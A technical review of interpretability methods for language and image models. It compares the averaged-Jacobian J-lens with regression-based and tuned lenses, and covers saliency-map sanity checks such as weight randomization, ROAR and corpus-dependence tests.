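Let h be an intermediate activation, and let y be the average of the final-layer residual streams from the same position onwards. Yan and colleagues write y as a function of the activation, y = f(h). The linear prediction of y from h with the smallest average squared error has the slope matrix

W\* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

Here Cov(y, h) holds the covariances between outputs and activations, and the inverse of Cov(h) adjusts for the activations' own variances and correlations. It isn't obvious that W\*, which is fitted using only observed pairs of h and y, should agree with the averaged Jacobian, which is computed only from derivatives.

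Integration by parts connects them. Let p(h) be the density of activations over a large body of text. Its score, s(h) = ∇log p(h), points in the direction in which activations become more common. Since ∇p = p·s, the same steps that prove Stein's lemma give

E[J(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ],

where J(h) is the Jacobian of f. This score identity holds for any smooth, positive density, provided that f grows slowly enough. If the activations are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting it gives

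E[J(h)] = Cov(y, h) Σ⁻¹ = W\*.

When activations are Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the least-squares slope. This again follows from Stein's lemma, but here the activations vary naturally across texts instead of through noise that a researcher adds.

Real activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues write the score as its Gaussian part plus a remainder, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ) + r(h), which leads to an exact formula for the gap:

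W\* − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ].

When f is linear, the gap is zero for any distribution, because both quantities equal the slope of f. A gap can therefore arise only if f is nonlinear and the activations are non-Gaussian. For example, let h be the sum of two independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and let f(h) = h². The average derivative is 2E[h] = 4, but the least-squares slope is 6. Regression gives more influence to points far from the mean, and most of those lie on the right, where the curve is steep.

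### Measuring the error layer by layer

Even W\* has some error when f is curved, because no straight line fits a curve exactly. Yan and colleagues call this error the nonlinear bias. They calculate the total error by adding the square of this bias to the squared size of the gap between the two slope matrices.

This sum is correct only if the activations are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In general, the second term should be E‖(W\* − E[J])(h − μ)‖², the extra prediction error from using the wrong slope. In the waiting-time example, the best line has an average squared error of 12, and using a slope of 4 instead of 6 adds 8, for a total of 20, but the sum above gives 16.

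In the model Qwen3-8B, they found that both the nonlinear and the non-Gaussian errors shrink as the source layer approaches the output, as does the measured total error. They conclude that large errors explain why the J-lens is unreadable in early layers. But the trend is only weak evidence for their account, because almost any linear approximation improves when it has fewer layers to cover. At the final layer the map is the identity, so both errors are zero.

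A later experiment suggests that the nonlinear error can't fully explain the J-lens's failure in early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes only the backward pass, using the relevance rules behind RelP. The model and its activations stay the same, so W\* and its error do too. Yet in all but the smallest models tested, the new matrices found hidden concepts in early layers more often than the J-lens did. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. Some linear map can therefore recover such concepts from early layers, even if no linear map predicts the whole final-layer stream well. The gap between W\* and the averaged Jacobian may still contribute to the J-lens's failure.

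### The output depends on more than one activation

Writing y = f(h) assumes that the output depends on h alone. In a transformer, the output also depends on the residual streams at other positions, which attention heads read. The Jacobian measures the effect of changing h while those streams stay fixed, whereas a regression compares different texts, in which h and the other streams change together.

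This difference matters even when everything is Gaussian and linear. Let c and e be independent standard normal variables, and let

h = c + e and y = h + 2c.

Here c stands for the context, which affects both the activation and the output. With c fixed, raising h by 1 raises y by 1, so the derivative is 1 everywhere and so is its average. The regression slope is

Cov(y, h)/Var(h) = (Var(h) + 2 Cov(c, h))/Var(h) = (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

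When h is 1 unit higher in the data, c is on average half a unit higher, which adds 1 to y through the term 2c. The regression coefficient on h includes that extra effect. Statisticians call this confounding. The function is linear and the data are Gaussian, so neither of the two error terms explains the gap.

A slope of 1 is right for predicting how much y changes when someone patches h, while a slope of 2 is right for guessing y from an observed value of h.

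The score identity can be repaired by applying it separately within each context. Let u stand for all the other residual streams. If h is Gaussian once u is fixed, the averaged Jacobian equals

E_u[Cov(y, h | u) Cov(h | u)⁻¹],

which is the regression slope within one context, averaged over contexts. In the example, fixing c leaves only e to vary, and the slope within each context is 1.

The repaired version is harder to apply to a language model. Text consists of discrete tokens, and the other streams in a passage may determine h almost completely. In that case h varies little or not at all within a context, so the regression slope may not exist. The Jacobian still exists, because backpropagation can compute it even if the perturbed activation never occurs in real text.

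### Evidence from fitted lenses

Confounding gives a reason why the J-lens and the tuned lens behave so differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues trained the tuned lens to predict the model's output from each layer's activations (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). This training rewards the lens for using anything in the activations that predicts the output, whether or not changing it would change the output. In a question about the colour of Mars, early activations may already predict a colour word because of the surrounding text, which would help the tuned lens produce "red" before "Mars".

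If the regression account held closely, the J-lens and the tuned lens should have similar vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that their vectors are nearly orthogonal in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. In those layers, the tuned lens is almost the same as the logit lens, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and its better predictions come from its constant term, which doesn't depend on the activation. This shows that a fitted lens and a causal average can differ almost completely in the same layers, but it doesn't directly test the theorem, because the tuned lens is trained to match output probabilities rather than to minimize squared error.

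The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues designed for words of several tokens, provides a closer test. They asked Claude to write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied the difference by the inverse covariance of the activations. The result is roughly the regression side of Stein's lemma, with the word's probability as the output. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lemma's assumptions fail here, because the activations are not Gaussian and the probability depends on more than one activation.

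The template lens performed about as well as the J-lens at finding and swapping hidden concepts that are single tokens. So the regression account can be a useful approximation even where its assumptions don't hold. But in early layers the template lens sometimes predicted the final answer instead of the hidden concept, as the tuned lens does, and we should expect this error if confounding affects the fit.

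*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a different reason for preferring Jacobians. It argues that regression picks up associated concepts that later layers compute, whereas an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that computation. The claim about regression is sound, but the derivative is also taken through every later layer. If later layers turn "Miles Davis" into "trumpet" through a smooth function, the Jacobian includes that step to first order, and the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues depend on this. The Jacobian leaves out associations that arise only because the context changes too, and the effects of changes large enough to alter the later layers' behaviour.

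### Jacobian energy

The J-lens gives equal weight to every pair of a source position and a later target position, but some pairs have much larger Jacobians than others. Yan and colleagues define the Jacobian energy of a pair as

E_ℓ(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²,

the squared size of the matrix that connects an activation at position t to the final layer at position t′. They found that total energy falls with depth, and that a small fraction of pairs holds most of it, increasingly so in later layers.

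The high-energy pairs formed two patterns, which Yan and colleagues call "short horizons" and "sparse concepts". In the first, the source and target were the same position or close together, especially in late layers, where the model is about to predict the next token. In the second, one position affected many later positions or was affected by many earlier ones.

A minority of pairs can hold most of the energy without dominating the average, because energy depends on the squared slopes and the average depends on their signed sum. If one pair has a slope of 10 and 99 pairs have a slope of 1, the first pair has about half the energy (100 out of 199) but contributes only 9% of the sum (10 out of 109). Two pairs with slopes of 10 and −10 can hold nearly all the energy and contribute nothing to the average.

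A more direct test is to build the lens from fewer pairs. Yan and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B with 200 texts, keeping only the pairs with the highest energy or only those in certain positions. They tested each lens on the six kinds of prompt from the original J-lens paper. They counted the layer and position combinations at which a hidden concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens, and the number of consecutive final layers at which the lens ranked the correct next token first.

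| Pairs in the average | Places where the concept appears | Final layers with the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 20% increased the concept count by 18%. The count rose on five of the six kinds of prompt, for example from 40.07 to 48.40 on questions in other languages, and fell slightly on multi-step questions, from 16.58 to 16.35. Keeping only the 1% of pairs with the largest Jacobians still improved next-token prediction slightly, but it revealed fewer hidden concepts than the full lens, with a count of 16.45.

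Yan and colleagues present the gain from keeping only the highest-energy 10% to 20% of pairs as support for their theory, but it fits the regression account poorly. If the full average were valuable because it best predicts the average of future outputs, discarding at least 80% of the pairs should make it worse. The improvement suggests that predicting those outputs and revealing hidden concepts are different goals, and that many low-energy pairs mostly add noise when the goal is to reveal concepts.

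In the last two rows, Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two patterns. They expected that removing same-position pairs would weaken next-token prediction and leave the concepts intact. Both measures fell, so the patterns are not independent. The same-position lens kept 91% of the full lens's concept count, a stronger result than Gurnee and colleagues found for a similar variant, perhaps because the measure counts every layer at which the concept appears. Without a logit-lens score on the same measure, we can't tell how much of that count comes from averaging Jacobians.

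Unusual positions in a text can also distort the mean. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* refitted the lens without the first 32 positions of each text. The lens's median rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, but was still about 100 times worse than the logit lens's. Leaving out the first few positions made no meaningful difference in Sonnet 4.5, so this problem may depend on the model.

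### An average unlike its members

Ostrow and colleagues object to the regression account because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They start by asking instead whether an average Jacobian resembles any of the Jacobians that went into it.

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions. Suppose that every matrix in a collection has the same three input directions and the same three output directions, with stretch factors of 4, 2 and 1 assigned to them at random. The average of many such matrices stretches each direction by a factor of about (4 + 2 + 1)/3, or 2.33, so no direction stands out in the average, although one does in every individual matrix.

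Ostrow and colleagues prove the general version, in which the factors decay exponentially as e^(−β), e^(−2β) and so on. The average has a flat set of singular values no matter how steep the decay is within each matrix. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the network treats all these directions alike in each context.

One study compared individual Jacobians with their average in four models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, it used 96 passages from 16 sources, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems, recipes and contracts. It computed the exact Jacobian from the middle of the network to the last block, one token ahead, at eight positions in each passage, which gave 768 matrices per model. The average differed visibly from the individual matrices in two-dimensional plots of the 100 largest singular values,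 and plots of the corresponding input and output directions showed a similar difference.

The comparison shows that the average is a poor guide to how strongly a typical Jacobian stretches its inputs. It doesn't show that the average is wrong about any particular direction. Matrix multiplication is linear, so for a fixed direction v,

E[J]v = E[Jv].

The average Jacobian gives the exact mean first-order effect of moving along a direction v, but it doesn't show how much that effect varies from one context to another.

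### Magnitude and coherence

To find out which directions survive the averaging, Ostrow and colleagues split the size of E[J]v into three factors. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from a source position in context c to the final layer τ tokens later, and let G_c be its average over τ within that context. For a direction v of length 1, the factors are

- magnitude: a = E‖K(c, τ)v‖, the average size of the effect over all contexts and lags;
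- lag coherence: ρ_τ = E‖G_c v‖ / a, the share of that size that remains after averaging over lags;
- context coherence: ρ_c = ‖E[G_c v]‖ / E‖G_c v‖, the share of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts.

Multiplying them cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

a · ρ_τ · ρ_c = ‖E[G_c v]‖ = ‖E[J]v‖.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because the length of an average can't exceed the average length. The direction that the lens stretches most is the one with the largest product of the three factors.

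In an example with two contexts and two lags, the effects along a single output direction are 4 and 2 in the first context and 1 and −3 in the second. The magnitude is (4 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5. Averaging over lags gives 3 and −1, whose absolute values have a mean of 2, so lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging those two values over contexts gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product of the magnitude and the two coherences is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

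The two coherences depend on the order of averaging. If we average over contexts first, lag coherence becomes 0.67 and context coherence becomes 0.6, although the product is still 1. A low score on either one therefore doesn't identify a unique cause of the cancellation.

This decomposition doesn't require Gaussian activations, and it allows the output to depend on the rest of the context. It also holds for any collection of matrices, so it can't by itself explain why the lens produces meaningful words. A token's J-lens vector is a sum of the lens's input directions, each weighted by its singular value and by how well its output direction matches the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Coherent directions therefore get more weight, but only if they lead towards that token.

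None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost none or almost all of the variance in the activations. This is consistent with J-space containing only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance while still strongly affecting the output.

They also apply lag coherence to a case in which Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence. The lens returned "orange", and they reason that a concept maintained throughout a passage is coherent across positions. But lag coherence describes how the output responds at different distances, averaged over the texts used to build the lens. A concept can be present at every position of one prompt even if its effects in those other texts change from token to token.

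### Tests on hidden Markov models

To test the theory more fairly, a researcher needs features whose coherence can be set in advance. Ostrow and colleagues built these with a hidden Markov model, a random process whose internal state is only partly visible in its output. The model had three independent hidden variables, each at one of several positions on a ring. At every step, a variable either moved in a set way, with some random jitter, or jumped to a random position. About one token in five revealed the variables' positions, and the rest were blank.

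They varied one property at a time. A variable that rarely jumps has lasting effects on later predictions, so its magnitude is high. A variable that moves around the ring pushes the predictions in a different direction at each step, which lowers its lag coherence. To lower context coherence, they sometimes displayed the opposite of a variable's true place, and the previous token included a key that showed whether they had done so.

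The best possible predictor for such a process is a Bayes filter, which computes the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far. Ostrow and colleagues derived the three factors exactly for this filter. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next token, from eight random starts per task, and checked whether the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order.

| Property they varied | Values | Prediction for the Bayes filter | Order in the transformer |
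|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of not jumping | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Turn at each step | 0°, 90°, 180° | Lag coherence 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one run at the second layer |
| Chance of showing the opposite place | 50%, 12.5%, 0% | Context coherence 0, 0.75, 1 | As predicted, but with more noise |

The agreement with the Bayes filter mainly checks the algebra. The transformers are a stronger test of the theory because nobody built the filter's equations into them. The theory can predict only the transformers' ranking, because the lens measures effects on logits in a transformer and on probabilities in the filter.

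The transformers departed from the theory most clearly on context coherence. Their coherence was much higher than the filter's value of zero for the variable whose display was reversed half the time, but lower than predicted for the more coherent variables. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may favour information they can process in the same way in every context. The least coherent variable could also score higher if its direction overlaps with those of more coherent features. Several lens directions matched other features of the task, including the key and whether the current token revealed anything.

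They also predicted when two variables would swap ranks. By their formula, a variable that turns 90° at each step and has a 0.95 chance of not jumping should tie with a stationary variable whose chance is about 0.65. The Bayes filter's ranking switched at the predicted points. In 220 transformers trained around those points, the switch occurred up to about 0.07 away from the prediction, too early at one layer and too late at the other.

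These results show that the lens favours large, consistent effects when a small transformer has learned a simple process. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models. They did not measure the coherence of concepts such as "spider" in a large language model, so the theory's explanation of the J-lens's successes in such models is still a hypothesis.

The theory suggests ways to change what a lens detects. The ordinary average favours effects that stay constant over later tokens. Multiplying the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging favours effects that rotate at rate ω. In the ring task, this weighting emphasised the variables rotating at the chosen rate. In a language model, it might emphasise information that changes with each word, such as syntax.

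### Effects that cancel

The average misses an effect completely if its sign depends on the context in a balanced way. Let

y = cx,

where c is 1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, whatever the value of x. The slope with respect to x is c, so its size is 1 for every input, but its mean is 0. In Ostrow and colleagues' terms, the magnitude is 1 and the context coherence is 0. The variable whose display is reversed half the time is a case of this kind.

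Regression also gives a slope of zero, because Cov(y, x) is zero. A larger corpus only brings the estimate closer to zero. Partial cancellation still shrinks the average. If c is 1 in 60% of contexts, the mean slope is 0.2, a fifth of the effect's size in any one context.

Opposite effects could also cancel in a language model when words such as "not" reverse meaning. Strengthening the concept "good" might make praise more likely after "the film was" and less likely after "the film was not". If both kinds of context were equally common and the effects equally strong, the averaged Jacobian would show no connection between "good" and praise.

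### The average gradient outer product

Squaring before averaging prevents this cancellation. For a single output f, the average gradient outer product is the matrix

M = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes for inputs i and j. The mean squared slope along any direction v is then

vᵀMv = E[(∇f · v)²].

For y = cx, M is E[c²] = 1, so M retains the effect that cancels out in the mean. The diagonal entries of M are the averaged squared slopes that earlier sensitivity methods used, and the other entries show how pairs of inputs act together. For f = c(x₁ − x₂), the mean gradient is (0, 0), while M has 1 in both diagonal entries and −1 in the other two. The negative entries show that the two inputs act in opposite directions, but not which of them raises the output, because M is the same whether c is always 1, always −1 or a mixture of the two.

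With many outputs, the corresponding matrix is E[JᵀJ], which loses both the sign of an effect and which output it changes. A direction that raises the logit for "hot" gets the same score as one that raises the logit for "cold" by the same amount. The matrix can rank directions by how much they affect the outputs, but it can't replace the J-lens because it can't translate an activation into words.

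Researchers have mainly used the average gradient outer product to study what networks learn. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that for a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. WᵀW shows which input directions the layer amplifies. In networks trained to recognize features such as smiles and neckties in photographs, the agreement between the two matrices ranged from 0.970 to 0.998.

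Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. If the rest of the network computes g from Wx, the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ∇g, and therefore

M = Wᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] W.

M is exactly proportional to WᵀW when the averaged matrix between Wᵀ and W is a multiple of the identity. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that, so the close match between M and WᵀW is an empirical finding about trained networks. Researchers call the proposed relation the Neural Feature Ansatz. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a rival account, whose proponents derive it from first principles.

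Computing M requires only a predictor with gradients, so M can also be computed for models that don't learn features by themselves. The method in the 2022 paper alternates between training such a model and computing M, which determines the input directions that the next round emphasizes.

The missing sign is harmless in some applications, such as measuring how different two images look, because the distance between two images doesn't depend on which comes first. *JLD* (2026) measures this distance by averaging the squared responses of an image encoder over many images and positions, and keeping the 64 most sensitive of 384 directions. It can then compare any two images along those directions without computing more gradients.

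For interpreting a language model, the two kinds of average are most useful together. For any direction v,

E‖Jv‖² = ‖E[J]v‖² + E‖(J − E[J])v‖².

The left side is the mean squared effect. On the right, the first term is the part that the averaged Jacobian keeps, and the second is the variation it discards. For y = cx, the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 with balanced signs and 1 = 0.04 + 0.96 with the 60% split. If the left side is large and the first term on the right is small, the direction has strong effects that the J-lens can't show.

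The squared average takes more computation. The J-lens recipe backpropagates from a sum over all target positions, and squaring the result would include products of slopes from different positions, which could cancel. One can avoid this by backpropagating from each target position separately, or by giving each position a random sign before adding, so that these products average to zero over repeated runs.

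## Telling recovered structure from artefact

A clean pattern in an averaged explanation can come from the trained model, the data or the averaging itself. We can't tell which by looking at the pattern, because averaging keeps whatever the samples have in common and shrinks the rest.

Suppose each single-gradient map is a fixed pattern with variance 1 plus independent noise with variance 9. Two such maps have a correlation of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Averaging 50 gradients for each map lowers the noise variance to 0.18 and raises the correlation to 0.85. The maps now look clean, but the fixed pattern they share could be the object that the network recognizes or the outlines in the photograph. In a language model, it could be words that are common in any text.

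### Randomizing the weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values in 17 stages, working down from the output, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with maps from normally trained networks.

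The plain gradient changed in both the random-weight and shuffled-label tests, and SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the shuffled-label test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each rectifier during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps from random weights as from trained ones. For a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, Guided Backpropagation's maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after all the weights were randomized.

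Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies each average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so shapes from the photograph remain visible even when the slopes are random.

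Slopes can also trace outlines without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one untrained convolutional filter, a rectifier and a sum. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and the filter has weights 2, −3, 2, every unit away from the ends of the row is on except the one centred on the first bright pixel, whose input is 2 − 15 + 10 = −3. The slope is 1 for pixels in the uniform areas and −1, 4, −1 around the edge. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives practically the same slopes because the noise almost never switches that unit on, so averaging can preserve an edge that did not come from training.

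### Disputes over the randomization test

The test may favour noisy methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a common measure of similarity between maps is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that returned random pixels would pass easily. In the example at the start of this section, averaging raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.85 without changing the fixed pattern. If that pattern came from layers that the test had not yet randomized, the average would look less sensitive to the model than the single gradient, only because it contains less noise.

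Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whether trained or not. Skip connections preserve even more structure. In a 34-layer residual network, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were still clearly correlated. On a different test that replaced parts of the image with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it had failed the randomization test.

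Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so both networks could reasonably highlight it. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation produced different maps for the trained network and a random one. Similar maps before and after randomization therefore don't prove that a method ignores the model. A method can also produce different maps without being faithful, as the random-pixel method does.

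Random models are a useful comparison for language models too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger set of features that are rarely active. Automatic scores of how well a description fits each feature were similar for trained and randomized models.

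Neither study tested averaged Jacobians, but the same control would work for the J-lens. A researcher could randomize the layers, keep the trained unembedding matrix, and refit the lens. If hidden concepts still appeared as often as before, the readout would not depend on what the layers had learned.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and rerunning the network is a natural test of faithfulness. But the altered images look unlike the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced remove and retrain, or ROAR, to separate the two causes. It has four steps:

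1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, averaged over five training runs.

If a ranking is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should remove the useful information, so a network retrained on the remaining pixels should have low accuracy. Retraining makes a large difference. With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 0.5%, while a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images.

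Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Networks trained on intact images reach 84.5% on Food-101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
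| Edge detector | 69.6 | 69.1 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 78.8 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9 | 82.4 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 8.3 | 73.1 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 74.2 | 9.2 |

Plain SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient and much worse than a random ranking. The squared version averages the squares of the same noisy gradients, and removing the inputs it ranked highest left the new network almost nothing it could use. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only some forms of averaging help.

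The reverse-test column suggests that the sign of the scores is partly to blame. This test removes the top 90% of pixels and keeps the lowest-ranked tenth. For SmoothGrad, accuracy is 83.1% with the lowest-ranked tenth and 83.3% with the highest-ranked tenth, so both hold far more information than a random tenth. The ranking used signed scores, which put strongly negative slopes at the bottom, and these slopes probably fall on the dish as often as strongly positive ones do. Removing the "top" 90% would then leave many of the most informative pixels in place.

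A fairer test of SmoothGrad would rank pixels by the absolute value of the averaged gradient, as many saliency maps do. But the sign can't explain the whole difference, because squaring a single gradient also removes the sign, and that did only slightly better than a random ranking.

The shape of a map also affects its score. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that much of the picture can be recovered after scattered ones are removed, whereas the squared version and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than its own, and that smoothing its own maps removed the difference. A map can therefore score better after a change that adds no information about the network.

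*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Such clues raise accuracy, so they may account for some of plain SmoothGrad's 83.1% if the missing pixels follow the shape of the dish, but they can't account for the squared version's 8.3%.

More fundamentally, ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels held for a new network, which may differ from how much the original network used them. Hooker and colleagues demonstrate their test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They rank the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy falls as soon as they start removing these features, which they treat as an error of the older test. With retraining, accuracy holds until they start removing the informative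 features.

But the original model probably did use the uninformative features, because all 16 contain a shared source of noise that the model can subtract. As a smaller example, suppose x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z determines the label and η is noise. The second feature carries no information about z, yet the best predictor is x₁ − x₂. Removing x₂ damages that predictor, so an explanation that gives x₂ a high score correctly reflects how the predictor works.

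VarGrad's strong ROAR results show that the places where the slope varies most under noise tend to be where photographs carry information about their class. But VarGrad doesn't measure contributions in general, since it scores every feature of a linear model zero.

### Planted ground truth

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a task that a network can solve in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld pasted together pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. They divided the classes into two groups and always took the label from the picture in the first group, so a network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. They trained an 18-layer residual network to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, maps from this network highlighted only the relevant picture, while maps from a random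 network, or one not trained on the task, highlighted both.

These maps came from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. They show that a single-point derivative can find the right object in a favourable case, but they are not evidence about averaged derivatives. Expected gradients, which are averaged, passed a comparable test on the digit classifier whose images had the answer encoded in a corner.

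Ostrow and colleagues used hidden Markov models as planted ground truth for the J-lens. Because they knew the hidden variables at every step, they could fit the direction each one occupied in the transformer's residual stream and compare it with the lens directions. They repeated the comparison with directions fitted in reverse, to predict the variables from the stream, and the results were consistent, although the match was slightly weaker. This is good evidence that the lens can recover real structure without the variables being specified in advance. It doesn't show how often the lens returns something spurious in a large model, where most of the structure is unknown.

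### Changing the corpus

A population average depends on the inputs as well as on the model, so researchers can test it by refitting it on different data. For the image-comparison method in *JLD*, lenses fitted on two separate halves of a set of 100 images overlapped the full lens by 0.935 to 0.963. Identical lenses would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.17 if they keep 64 of 384 directions. The overlaps are slightly inflated because each half supplied half the images used to fit the full lens. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) uses the J-lens to score a model's answers and reports rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990 when the corpus changed.

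Splitting a corpus in half tests only for sampling error. Both halves share any peculiarity of the corpus, so the lens can be very stable and still reflect the choice of text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by fitting J-lenses to English and Chinese web text and applying them to the same activations. In Ministral-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the two lenses gave different top words for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted to separate samples of the same language differed for only 1% to 10% of prompts.

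In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was prompted in Chinese for the capital of the United Kingdom. The English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London. Both can be correct averages if strengthening the concept of London makes the English word more likely in English text and the Chinese word more likely in Chinese text. Each lens would then show the typical effect in its own corpus.

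We can't tell which language a model is working in from the script of a J-lens readout, because the script can depend on the lens. On 39 of the 80 prompts in Qwen, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens, though the activations were identical. This weakens Gurnee and colleagues' inference that the model was working in English on a Chinese prompt, which they based on English words in the middle-layer readouts.

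The concept was more stable than the word. He and colleagues broke the unembedding matrix into features that several words can share, such as one common to the English and Chinese names for London. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top word, the same feature contributed most to both words' scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. That leaves many cases in which the disagreement goes beyond translation. English and German lenses also disagreed often, so a difference in script isn't the only cause.

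### A failed replication on GPT-2

An attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 shows that common words can be mistaken for a result. The replicators compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers they tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

The code was probably correct. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the averaged Jacobian, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network to within one part in a million. Two other checks showed that the scores were misleading.

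The logit lens and the J-lens end with the same normalization and unembedding steps, which add a fixed amount to each token's score whatever the activation. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, this fixed term had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. A lens can therefore rank the right token fairly high just by favouring common tokens. Subtracting the term at the first layer worsened the logit lens's typical rank from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Ordering GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random would give a rank of about 25,000, so the J-lens's better-than-random rank at that layer came entirely from the fixed term.

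The replicators also tried keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each J-lens matrix. The J-lens then seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, all of them generic, such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two coordinates of the residual stream that are known to take extremely large values in GPT-2. Keeping only these entries had made the lens rank common tokens first.

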